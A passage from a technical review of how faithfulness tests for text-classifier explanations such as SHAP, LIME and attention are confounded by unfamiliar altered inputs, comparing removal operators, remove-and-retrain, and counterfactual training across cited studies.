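Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, support this view by arguing from the theory of causality that dropping a feature should mean intervening on it. The stand-in values for absent features should then be chosen without regard to the features that remain, even if the resulting combination never occurs in practice. They therefore think SHAP's software is right to use this method, but that its official justification, which treats the method as an approximation to realistic averages, is wrong.

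The alternative is to fill gaps only with realistic material, but this can assign importance to features the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input. When they filled gaps realistically, it still received a nonzero Shapley value because it is correlated with the features the model did use. Its Shapley value was zero when they ignored those correlations.

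The same can happen with text. Suppose a classifier ignores "lifeless", but reviews that contain "lifeless" usually also contain "dull". If an explainer hides "dull", keeps "lifeless" and fills the gap with realistic words, those words will mostly be negative, so the average output stays high. The explainer then credits "lifeless" for an output it didn't affect.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between realistic fillers and interventions depends on the purpose. Realistic fillers suit someone studying cancer genes, who wants to learn about the data, while someone refused a loan should prefer an explanation based on interventions because they want to learn about the bank's model.

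Their loan experiment is weak support for the second claim. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the top ones to their average values, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The intervention-based ranking did much better. But in a linear model, the intervention-based Shapley value of a feature is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. The test therefore altered inputs in the same way as the intervention-based explainer, which was bound to do better.

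Both the mortality model and the loan model are also linear. A linear model treats a feature the same way on every input, including unrealistic ones. Neural networks behave differently on unrealistic inputs, and *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) calls querying them on such inputs a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) adds that a model can match the true relationship perfectly on all realistic inputs and still get misleading Shapley values because of its behaviour on unrealistic ones.

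In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) accept that removing words can produce out-of-distribution texts, but argue that a faithful explainer must reveal a model's anomalous behaviour to users. They therefore test explainers on texts with small changes that flip the predicted label, since these stay closer to ordinary language.

A removal test correctly measures what the classifier does when words are missing, which is useful if users might submit notes or truncated reviews. But it doesn't show that the classifier relied on the removed words when it classified the full text. The classifier that returns 0.50 without "the" did not label one review negative and another positive because of "the", since both reviews contain it. Concluding that the classifier relied on a word also requires assuming that it treats fragments much as it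 treats whole texts.

### What classifiers do with a few leftover words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) give reasons to doubt that assumption in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the word that seemed least important to the model, for as long as the model kept its original prediction. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, answering questions about an image, and labelling sentence pairs as in e-SNLI.

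One passage says that the inventor Nikola Tesla spent money from an investor, Astor, on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When Feng and colleagues reduced the question to the single word "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across the three tasks, the reduced texts averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words.

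People could not do the same. On questions about passages, their score fell from 81 with the full question to 32 with the reduced one. On pairs of sentences where the second sentence follows from the first, their accuracy fell from 76% to 28%. The drop was smaller for contradictions, from 76% to 61%, and very small for neutral pairs. Feng and colleagues also showed people a reduced text next to one of the same length with words removed at random, and people preferred each about equally often.

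"Did" would count as an excellent explanation under sufficiency. Keeping only that word gives a score of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the full question's score of zero. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Training did not teach the model to be less confident on texts that support no answer, so its confidence stays high.

Another of their results suggests that these responses are not entirely arbitrary. They gave 150 of the reduced sentences to a model with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among three labels. The two models probably agree this often because they learned something similar from the data. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the second sentences in this dataset contain artifacts that let a model predict the label without the first sentence. If "dancing" on its own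 signals "contradiction" in the training data, an explanation that highlights it may be faithful even if it looks odd to a person.

They report similar results for sentiment analysis, where short fragments are harder to judge. The word "dull" alone is a good reason to call a review negative, so a classifier's confidence on a one-word text is a problem only if that word carries no sentiment.

Removing a single word can also expose a real weakness in the model. Another question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", about a passage that gives the practice sites of two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest importance score, and the model's confidence hardly changed when the word was removed, even though the question no longer specified a team. Feng and colleagues attribute this fault to the model, not the importance score. The shortened question is also close to ordinary English,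 so unfamiliar wording is a weak explanation for the model's behavior.

Hsia and colleagues show that test scores can change greatly even when a classifier behaves the same on ordinary text. On film reviews, they raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of LIME from 0.38 to 0.82, without changing the predictions or explanations on ordinary reviews. The score for explanations that highlighted random words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's original score.

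A user who submitted only whole reviews could not tell the high-scoring classifiers from the original. Comprehensiveness rose sharply although the explanations and predictions had not changed, so it is more sensible to treat it as a measure of behaviour on fragments than as a measure of faithfulness. That behaviour can have almost nothing to do with how the classifier handles whole reviews. Hsia and colleagues were trying to raise the scores, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training produces gaps this large. They also cite earlier work in which researchers manipulated the outputs of SHAP and LIME by exploiting how classifiers behave on unfamiliar inputs.

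### Signs that the confound is present

The most direct way to check whether the training data determined a classifier's outputs on altered texts is to train it several times, changing only the seed, and give every copy the same full and altered texts. If the copies agree on the full texts but differ widely on the altered ones, the training data did not determine the outputs that the test measures. Comparing outputs is more informative than comparing explanations because explanations also vary with the explainer's sampling noise.

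Removing larger units of text may help. *More Than Words* (2021) applied SHAP to whole sentences of film reviews instead of tokens. In 53% of cases, SHAP put exactly the same sentences in the top quarter for two BERT classifiers that differed only in initialisation. This may be partly because removing a whole sentence usually leaves readable text, but a short list of sentences is also easier to match exactly than a long list of tokens.

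**High confidence on nearly empty texts.** To check for this, a tester can submit an empty text, a text made only of mask tokens, and a few dozen texts of one to three random words. Suppose the classifier gives an empty text a 0.90 probability of "negative" and a 0.10 probability of "positive". If two reviews, one negative and one positive, each start with a 0.95 probability for their own label, removing every word lowers that probability by only 0.05 for the negative review but by 0.85 for the positive one. The same explainer will seem to work much better on positive reviews, so it helps to report scores separately for each label.

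Confidence is an unreliable way to filter out strange texts. Manna and Sett keep an altered text only if the classifier's confidence in its prediction is above 70%, partly to exclude out-of-distribution inputs. Their texts are close to ordinary language, so the filter may do little harm. In a removal test, it would keep the text "did", which has a confidence of 0.91, and even "dancing", which Feng and colleagues' model labelled a contradiction with a confidence of 0.706.

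Removing words at random normally lowers accuracy somewhat, because some of those words are evidence. A film review of several hundred words can usually lose a tenth of them with little effect on the prediction, as Hsia and colleagues' original score of 0.01 for random explanations suggests. In a ten-word sentence, one deletion can remove the only opinion. So if accuracy falls sharply after light random removal, unfamiliar text is a more likely cause when the texts are long than when they are short.

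Removing the same words in two different ways helps separate the effect of losing the words from the effect of the altered text. Hase and colleagues did this with BERT on film-review sentences, and accuracy differed by up to 10.45 points between removal operators. Because the removed words were the same, the difference must come from how the classifier responds to what each operator leaves in their place. Basu and Chakraborty use more than one operator for this reason.

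*GInX-Eval* (2023), which studies classifiers for graphs (networks of linked points), suggests starting by removing the features that the explanation ranks lowest, which should leave accuracy unchanged. In its experiments accuracy fell, but not after the classifiers were trained further on the reduced graphs, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had caused the fall. A tester can check a text classifier in the same way by deleting the lowest-ranked words. A fall could also mean that the explanation ranked the words wrongly, so this check works best with several explainers. If the output falls whichever explainer chose the words, unfamiliarity is the likelier cause.

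Using random deletions as a baseline removes some of the confound, because they make a text strange too. The baseline helps less if deleting the top-ranked words makes the text even stranger. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that masking a text's highest-scoring tokens one after another can closely resemble an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for small changes that make a model fail. An explainer that queries the classifier on thousands of fragments may find such changes by accident. Random deletions rarely produce them, so the explanation would beat the baseline partly because it had found the classifier's weak spots.

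## Choosing how words are removed or replaced

An explanation's score can depend on how the tester removes words. Deleting "dull" from the three-word text lowers the classifier's output by 0.15, from 0.95 to 0.80. If the tester instead replaces "dull" with a mask token and the classifier returns 0.60, the output falls by 0.35, even though the classifier, text and explanation are unchanged. The table adds invented values for masking the other two words.

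| Word | Output if deleted | Fall | Output if masked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| lifeless | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| film | 0.95 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Deleting "film" never changes the output, but masking it lowers the output by 0.20. That drop must come from the mask token, and part of the 0.35 drop for "dull" probably does too. Subtracting 0.20 from every drop would be a crude correction, because the token's effect may depend on the words around it. The ranking of words by effect also changes, with "dull" first under deletion but second under masking.

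### What each operator does to a sentence

A removal operator is a rule for making a word absent. The table shows seven removal operators applied to "dull" in "the acting was dull".

| Operator | What the classifier receives | Question the result answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "the acting was" | What is the output for the shorter text? |
| Mask token | "the acting was ___", with a placeholder token in the gap | What is the output when a placeholder stands in for the word? |
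| Zero embedding | the same positions, with zeros in place of the numbers that represent "dull" | What does the network compute from a blank position? |
| Attention masking | the same positions, with "dull" cut off from the rest | What does the network compute when it cannot use the word? |
| Averaging over fill-ins | "the acting was good", "the acting was poor" and so on | Does the word add anything to what its context suggests? |
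| Words from other texts | "the acting was Tuesday" | Does the word do more than an unrelated one? |
| Meaning-changing edit | "the acting was brilliant" | Does a text with a different meaning get a different output? |

Deletion is the easiest method to apply and the only one that shortens the text. BERT and similar models attach a position to each token, so deleting a word also moves every later word forward. Attention masking keeps the remaining words in their original positions and sets the weight that other tokens give to the removed word to zero. With a zero embedding, the other words can still attend to the blank position. Attention masking and zero embeddings require access to the network's internals, whereas the other methods work through ordinary inputs.

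How well a mask token works depends on the model's training with it. BERT's general language training at least included the token, but GPT-2, an early decoder model, was trained to predict the next token, without masks. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention explanations of GPT-2 on 100 film-review sentences. The win rate against random words was 59.8% when words were deleted, 12.9% when they were replaced with a token for unknown words, and 13.4% when they were replaced with a padding token. They attribute the two low figures to degenerate outputs, so those figures are very weak evidence about the explanations.

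Averaging over fill-ins uses a language model to suggest replacements. If $p(w)$ is the probability that the model gives to word $w$ in the gap, and $f(x_w)$ is the classifier's output with $w$ filled in, the output for the "absent" word is

$$\sum_w p(w)\, f(x_w)$$

The sum includes the original word, which limits how far the probability can fall when BERT strongly predicts that word. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT fills the gap before "stone" with "stepping" 97.9% of the time. The average is therefore almost entirely the original output, and the probability cannot fall by more than 1 − 0.979 = 0.021, however much the classifier relies on the word. In "hot air balloons", the limit for "hot" is 0.0003.

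Pham and colleagues call such scores unfaithful. They found that the scores of these words stayed near zero even after they randomised the weights of the classifier's final layer. The near-zero score correctly shows that "stepping" gives the classifier little information beyond what "stone" provides, but testing whether the classifier used "stepping" requires a different operator.

Words from other texts avoid this problem because they are chosen without regard to context. Basu and Chakraborty draw them at random from other examples in the dataset and filter out words that indicate a label. For AG News, the filter blocked no words and let 18 topic words through. Across 490 filled-in texts, they found contamination in 3.7%. The win rate on those texts differed from the rest by 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

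### Which operators disturb a classifier least

Hase and colleagues compared the first five operators in the table. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, with different seeds, on SNLI (sentence pairs, as in e-SNLI) and SST-2 (film-review sentences). They removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens for each operator, and took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the operator produced stranger inputs.

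Attention masking and the mask token did best. The better of the two led the third-best operator by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI, 2.4 for BERT on SST-2, 4.7 for RoBERTa on SST-2 and 5.5 for RoBERTa on SNLI. The 10.45-point gap in the previous section was between zero embeddings and the mask token, for BERT on SST-2. Averaging over fill-ins was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator and took over ten times as long to run as the others.

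The last result is surprising because fill-ins are the only one of the five operators that leaves a complete sentence. Part of the gap may come from the procedure. For the other four operators, Hase and colleagues removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. For fill-ins, which are slow, they used only one set. Ten fragments that each keep a fifth of the words together contain about 89% of the words, so the vote was based on much more evidence. This difference does not affect the comparison among the other four operators. The language model may also add evidence for the wrong label when it has few words to work from.

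Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of an operator's quality, because a good operator has to remove the word's information as well as keep the input familiar. An operator that left the sentence unchanged would not reduce accuracy, but it would be useless for a removal test.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured both properties for image classifiers. Among the standard ways of blanking out part of an image, those that removed more information also produced less familiar images. Realistic fill-ins did not solve the problem, because they could put the same information back. When a classifier recognised a husky by the snow behind it, a generative model filled in the missing background with more snow. A language model can do the same in text by replacing "dull" with "boring". Nobody has shown that the trade-off is as strong for text, but Hase and colleagues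 measured only one of the two properties.

### How often the verdict depends on the operator

In Basu and Chakraborty's example of the "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the win rate fell from 92% with deletion to 68% when words from other texts filled the gaps. This replacement produced "gorgeous a seductive an", and the probability of "positive" was 0.61 instead of 0.72.

They made the same comparison for the attention explanations in their main experiment, keeping the top 20% of tokens each time. In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the operator moved the win rate across 55%, the top of their "near-random" range.

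| Model and dataset | Deletion | Words from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| LFM2, AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |

Three of the five lie within 9 points of each other and crossed the line mainly because they were close to it. The gap for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI is much larger, and it changes which kind of explanation looks better. When words were deleted, attention and gradient explanations had similar win rates of 86.4% and 83.7%. When words were replaced with words from other texts, attention fell to 42.6% while the gradient explanation stayed at 83.4%. The dataset alone can't explain the drop, because attention explanations of another model, Qwen, had win rates of 77.3% and 77.5% on the same task.

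Such gaps are rare in these results. On the three datasets of short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of 21 comparisons, but the median difference was only 1.7 points. The average was 4.6 points, nearly half of which comes from Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI alone. A tester can therefore expect two operators to roughly agree most of the time, but cannot know in advance which classifier will be the exception.

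On IMDB's long film reviews, four of the seven models instead had higher win rates when removed words were replaced with words from other texts than when they were deleted. Llama 3.2's win rate was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four fifths of a long review severely degrades the text, while replacement keeps its natural length. This is plausible, although the other three models had slightly lower win rates with replacement. None of these comparisons used SHAP or LIME, so the differences may not be the same size for those methods.

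### Explainers do best on their own operator

The invented values for the three-word text show how a test favours an explainer that removes words in the same way. An explainer that scores each word by deleting it ranks "dull" first, while one that masks each word ranks "lifeless" first. If the test deletes each explainer's top word, the deletion explainer scores 0.15 and the masking explainer 0.05. If the test masks the top word instead, the deletion explainer scores 0.35 and the masking explainer 0.45. Each explainer is bound to score higher on the test that uses its own removal method, because that test repeats the calculation the explainer used to rank the words.

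Pham and colleagues traced a published result to this effect. Kim and colleagues proposed an explainer that averages over replacement words suggested by BERT, and reported that it beat explainers that replace words with zeros or an unknown-word token. Their test also replaced words with BERT's suggestions. Pham and colleagues reproduced the result, then added a second test that deletes words and a simple explainer that also deletes them. They removed words until 20% were gone and averaged the classifier's output over the steps, so a lower average is better.

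| Dataset and test operator | Fill-in explainer | Deletion explainer |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT fill-ins | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| SST-2, deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI, BERT fill-ins | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI, deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |

On both datasets, the fill-in explainer was the best of four explainers on the fill-in test and the worst on the deletion test. The same happened with RoBERTa on SST-2. The researchers then used measures that remove nothing from the trained classifier's input, such as retraining it without the top words, and found no evidence that the fill-in explainer was better than simple deletion. They argue that this is partly because deleting one word barely affects the classifier's accuracy, so a single deletion makes the text only slightly unfamiliar to the classifier and leaves little for fill-ins to correct.

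On average, LIME deletes about half the words in each sample, which leaves many gaps to fill. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill them, LIME did consistently better on several retraining measures. It did not agree better with the words that people had highlighted, but that comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The advantage also arises in linear models, so it does not depend on neural networks behaving strangely. Picard and colleagues prove that zeroing a linear model's features and adding random noise to them favour different explainers. Zeroing a feature changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so explainers that multiply the two do best. Adding noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, so explainers that use only the weight do best. The proof covers any linear model, though their experiments, with more than 15 explainers and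 11 ways of altering the input, are all on images.

The ranking of words can also reverse depending on whether a test deletes every copy of a word or only one. Suppose a linear classifier gives "slow" a weight of 1 and "awful" a weight of 2, and a review contains "slow" five times and "awful" once. Deleting every copy lowers the output by 5 for "slow" and 2 for "awful", so "slow" ranks first. Deleting one copy lowers it by 1 for "slow" and 2 for "awful", so "awful" ranks first, though neither ranking is wrong.

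One fair way to compare LIME with SHAP is to give both explainers the test's operator. Hase and colleagues did this when they ran LIME with attention masking instead of its usual deletion, to match their test. The comparison then shows which explainer better describes the classifier's response to that operator. Another fair way is to test both with an operator that neither uses, which shows whether their rankings remain accurate under alterations they were not fitted to. Using deletion to compare a deletion-based LIME with a mask-based SHAP is unfair to SHAP, so a small lead for LIME would be very weak evidence that it is more faithful.

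### Edits that leave a natural text

A tester can avoid gaps by replacing words so that the text still reads naturally, but the result then reflects both the word removed and the word added. Suppose replacing "dull" with "brilliant" in the three-word text lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.30. Deleting "dull" accounts for 0.15 of that fall. The remaining 0.50 comes from adding "brilliant", so it would be a mistake to attribute it to "dull".

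Swapping a name can mislead in the opposite direction. A classifier might return 0.95 for a review that mentions any actor and 0.70 for one that mentions none. Swapping one actor's name for another changes nothing, while deleting the name lowers the output by 0.25. The swap shows that the classifier doesn't distinguish between the actors, which matters when checking for bias, but it can't show whether the classifier uses the presence of a name.

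Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, built a test from such edits. They trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a requested label. The test then has four steps:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the classifier's second choice of label.
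3. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.
4. Average the percentage of masked tokens over many texts. A lower average counts as more faithful.

With one editor on SST-2, changing a text's label took edits to 33.5% of its words on average when a simple gradient explainer chose the words, compared with 44.6% when they were chosen at random. These averages count texts whose label never changed as 50%, so the 44.6% means that the editor often failed to change the label when given random words.

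An editor is used because its texts resemble the classifier's usual input. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh checked this with two versions of Gemma-2b, a decoder model. They fine-tuned one on the classification task and used the other as released, already trained to follow general instructions. They called an altered text out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of original sentences. The table shows the share of altered SST-2 texts that were out-of-distribution when KernelSHAP chose which words to change.

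| Operator | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.6% | 81.4% |
| Unknown-word token | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Attention masking | 0% | 74.1% |
| Editor (three versions) | 0.7–0.9% | 1.7–6.4% |

The ranking of explainers was also similar across all the operators for the fine-tuned model, but only across the three editors for the instruction-tuned model. Attention masking, one of the two best operators for BERT, is therefore a poor choice for an instruction-tuned decoder. The share of texts that become out-of-distribution also depends on which words are deleted. For the instruction-tuned model, deleting the words that the simple gradient explainer ranked highest made only 19.9% of texts out-of-distribution, a quarter of the share for KernelSHAP's words.

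The near-zero figures for the fine-tuned model don't show that it handles unnatural text reliably. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain the figures by citing evidence that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unnatural language. But they use the model's own probabilities to detect unnatural language. After fine-tuning, those probabilities may not reflect that a text is odd, and the model could still respond to it arbitrarily.

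Even when the replacement text reads naturally, the test can favor a wrong explanation. The editor is given a target label and can write new evidence for it into any gap. If an explanation wrongly ranks "film" first, the editor might replace that word with "masterpiece" and change the label, although the classifier had ignored "film". The test therefore partly measures where new evidence fits. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the editor may change labels by exploiting the classifier's shortcuts.

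Manna and Sett use their label-flipping edits to test whether the explanation changes along with the prediction. They make three kinds of edit: replacing words with synonyms, altering characters, and changing names, places or numbers. With $\tau$ as the rank correlation between the explanations of the original and edited texts, their measure is

$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

The distance is 0 when the two rankings are identical and 1 when one reverses the other. A larger distance is better, on the assumption that a different prediction must have had different reasons.

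They describe this condition as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. An explainer that ranks words at random has an average $\tau$ near 0 and so a distance of about 0.5, which is a better score than an explainer gets if its rankings barely change. The condition may not even be necessary. If a classifier changes its label because a name was swapped, a faithful explanation could rank the name first in both texts and leave the other words in the same order.

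### Which operators to use

The evidence supports different operators for different models. For each model, the second operator should alter the text differently from the first.

| Classifier | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on word counts | Deletion of all copies | Deletion of one copy |
| Fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa | Attention masking or mask token | Deletion |
| Fine-tuned decoder model | Deletion | Words from other texts |
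| Instruction-tuned decoder model | Words from other texts | Deletion, or an editor's fill-ins |

When the tester can see only a BERT-type model's outputs, the mask token is the practical choice if the service accepts it. For any neural classifier, replacement with words from other texts is worth adding as a test on long reviews, where deletion removes hundreds of words at once. These words are chosen at random, so each result should be an average over several draws. The recommendation for instruction-tuned models is the least certain of the four. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's probabilities favour their editors, and they did not test words from other texts. Such replacements can also make a text read very strangely.

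Deletion and masking must remove the same words, and each needs its own random baseline. In the three-word text, removing one word lowers the output by an average of 0.07 under deletion and 0.33 under masking. Removing "dull" lowers it by 0.15 under deletion, which is more than twice the average, and by 0.35 under masking, which is barely above average. A report should also name the operator each explainer used, so that readers can see whether the test favoured one explainer.

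The two results should be reported side by side, because an average could hide a gap like the one between 86.4% and 42.6%. A third operator can give a result well outside the range of the first two, so Basu and Chakraborty claim too much when they suggest treating two conflicting results as informative bounds. On SST-2, GPT-2's attention explanations had win rates of 60.6% and 52.4% with their two main operators, but about 13% with the replacement tokens.

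Agreement between operators is better evidence than a result from one operator, but it can still mislead. In Picard and colleagues' image experiments, the insertion test ranked explainers much more consistently across operators than the deletion test did. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, so the consistent rankings mostly reflected how the classifier behaved on those images. Basu and Chakraborty's check on agreement is small and relies partly on four of the sentences where a gradient explanation chose a word such as "a". Both operators gave all four a win rate of 0%, but Basu and Chakraborty had judged those explanations wrong partly because the words looked irrelevant, which is a judgement of plausibility.

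## Training the model on altered texts

A better removal operator makes altered texts more like the texts a classifier was trained on, but the classifier still wasn't trained on altered texts. Researchers can address this by training a model on them. Some train new copies of the classifier, some train a separate evaluator, and some train the classifier that people will use. The test result applies to whichever model they trained.

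### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues call their procedure ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain. They designed it for images. On text it works like this:

1. Train a classifier and explain its output for every text in the training and test sets.
2. Remove the top-ranked 10% of words from every text in both sets.
3. Train a new classifier on the reduced training texts and measure its accuracy on the reduced test texts.
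4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger shares of the words, and with several random seeds.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen words. A good explanation lowers accuracy more than random removal does.

ROAR produces one accuracy curve for a whole dataset, so researchers can use it to compare explainers but not to evaluate the explanation of a single text. It also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image datasets and trained five networks on every altered training set, which comes to more than a thousand training runs. The basic gradient methods did no better than random rankings. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy gradient estimates, clearly beat random rankings.

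Retraining can also give the new model clues that the original never had. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained image classifier can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Text has a similar problem. Suppose an explainer ranks "dull" highly in negative reviews, so the tester masks it there but leaves it in positive reviews that contain "never a dull moment". In the altered data, "dull" signals a positive review, and accuracy may rise after the removal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another bias, related to the blurriness of image explanations, which has no obvious counterpart in a ranking of words.

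### When the text repeats itself

Redundant words are a more serious problem. Suppose that every negative review in a dataset contains both "dull" and "lifeless", that no positive review contains either, and that the classifier learned to rely on "dull" alone. A faithful explanation ranks "dull" first. But when the tester masks "dull" everywhere and trains a new classifier on the masked texts, the new classifier learns to use "lifeless" instead and is as accurate as before, so the faithful explanation scores no better than a random one.

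Hooker and colleagues knew of this limitation and hoped to detect redundancy by a sudden drop in accuracy when the last redundant feature was removed. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) instead compute a new explanation after each round of retraining, a method they call Recursive ROAR. In the example, the second classifier relies on "lifeless", so a faithful explainer now ranks that word first. The tester masks it too, and a third classifier can only guess.

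They masked 10% of the tokens per round and summarised each accuracy curve as a relative area between curves (RACU). This is the area between the curves for random masking and for the explanation, divided by the area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked. A RACU of zero means the explanation is no better than random. Suppose random masking gives accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 with none, half and all of the tokens masked, and the explanation gives 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50. With straight lines between the points, the areas are 0.10 and 0.25, so the RACU is 40%.

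The study covered eight datasets: two of film reviews, two of hospital records, one of sentence pairs (SNLI) and three of artificial stories with questions (bAbI). It tested gradient and attention explanations on RoBERTa and on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. The table shows some of the RACU scores as percentages.

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
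|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 7.6 | 26.1 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 3.1 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | 50.7 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-2 | 66.3 | 57.8 | 34.6 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

No method was best for every task and model. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients was worse than random for the LSTM but the best method for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that none of these explainers can be recommended for text in general, and that testers must measure faithfulness for each task and model. Accuracy usually fell most over the first 10 or 20% of tokens, which suggests that the rankings are noisier further down.

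Recomputing the explanation mattered most on the diabetes records, which are long and repetitive. On these records, the plain gradient beat random masking only in the recursive version. Even masking 10% of the tokens per round may be too coarse for such texts. With Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa scored 65% after about 51 tokens were masked at once, but 55% after just ten were masked one per round.

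None of these results concern LIME or SHAP. Madsen and colleagues say ROAR is not feasible for SHAP because the computation SHAP needs grows exponentially, but KernelSHAP avoids this by sampling. The remaining obstacle is the number of texts to explain. Their IMDB training set has 17,212 reviews, so LIME's default of 5,000 samples per review would mean 86 million classifier calls for each round, or about 3.9 billion for nine rounds with five seeds. Nine rounds on their 6,579 SST training sentences, with 500 samples per sentence and one seed, would take about 30 million calls. That is much more manageable, though the explanations would be noisier.

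### Adding reduced copies to the training data

Hase and colleagues instead change the original training, so that the classifier is ready for a removal test when training ends. In what they call counterfactual training, each text appears twice in its batch with the same label, once in full and once with only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens.

A fragment of a negative review can keep the negative label even if it is only the word "film", which is not negative by itself, because the same fragment also turns up among the positive reviews. The classifier cannot fit both labels, so its best prediction is the share of negative reviews among the texts that could have left that fragment. If "film" is equally common in both kinds of review, that share is about 0.50.

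Training on altered texts reduces accuracy slightly. Hase and colleagues trained BERT with and without altered texts on six datasets. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average with altered texts. It fell most on Evidence Inference, by 1.5 points, and did not fall on FEVER. These figures come from one model per dataset and training method, and the confidence intervals overlap on every dataset, so the true drop could be somewhat larger or close to zero.

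The gain on altered texts was much larger. On SNLI texts with random tokens removed, the new models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than the ordinary ones. The choice of operator also hardly mattered anymore. The only clear difference left was 2.23 points, between attention masking and zero embeddings with 80% of the tokens removed.

However, comprehensiveness scores got worse. The table shows the scores in percentage points for LIME and for a random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the one whose removal lowers the output most.

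| Dataset | Random search, ordinary training | Random search, counterfactual training | LIME, ordinary training | LIME, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.4 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| BoolQ | 55.8 | 31.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.8 | 26.5 | 47.6 | 34.0 |
| FEVER | 32.5 | 18.8 | 33.9 | 22.1 |
| MultiRC | 35.3 | 22.2 | 39.8 | 28.6 |
| SST-2 | 56.1 | 49.0 | 52.4 | 45.8 |

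The random search lost 24.16 points on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. Sufficiency changed much less, except on SNLI, where the random search got worse by 16.92 points.

Hase and colleagues warn against concluding that ordinary models are easier to explain, because on unfamiliar texts it is easy to find words whose removal sends the output to 0 or 1. In the earlier example, deleting "the" from a negative review lowered an ordinary classifier's output from 0.95 to 0.50. Counterfactual training would show the classifier many negative reviews without "the", all labelled negative. It would learn to return about 0.95 for them, and the fall of 0.45 would disappear. The explanation's faithfulness score would be lower but more meaningful, because the classifier would have learned both outputs from data.

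Some of the fall in scores may not be an artefact, though. Suppose the ordinary classifier relies on "dull" and ignores "lifeless", which usually appears in the same reviews. Counterfactual training gives it many fragments with "dull" removed but "lifeless" kept, most of them labelled negative, so it learns to use "lifeless" as a backup. Removing "dull" then has less effect because the classifier really depends on it less. The scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the fall has this cause.

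The best score that any method could reach also fell, so LIME's lower score does not mean that LIME got worse either. On BoolQ, the strongest search in the study scored 72.8 on the ordinary models and 47.8 on the new ones. LIME reached 71% of that score on the ordinary models and 76% on the new ones. Comparing raw comprehensiveness between the two kinds of model is as misleading as comparing it between any two classifiers.

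The reduced copies keep at most half of the tokens, while a comprehensiveness test usually keeps 80, 90 or 95%, so the classifier has to interpolate between the full texts and the heavily reduced ones it was trained on. The copies also lose words at random, while a test removes the words that an explainer chose. Hase and colleagues briefly tried training on real explanations. This took a lot of computation, the explanations kept changing as the model learned, and the scores sometimes resembled those of ordinary models, which suggests that the models had not become as robust.

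### A separate evaluator

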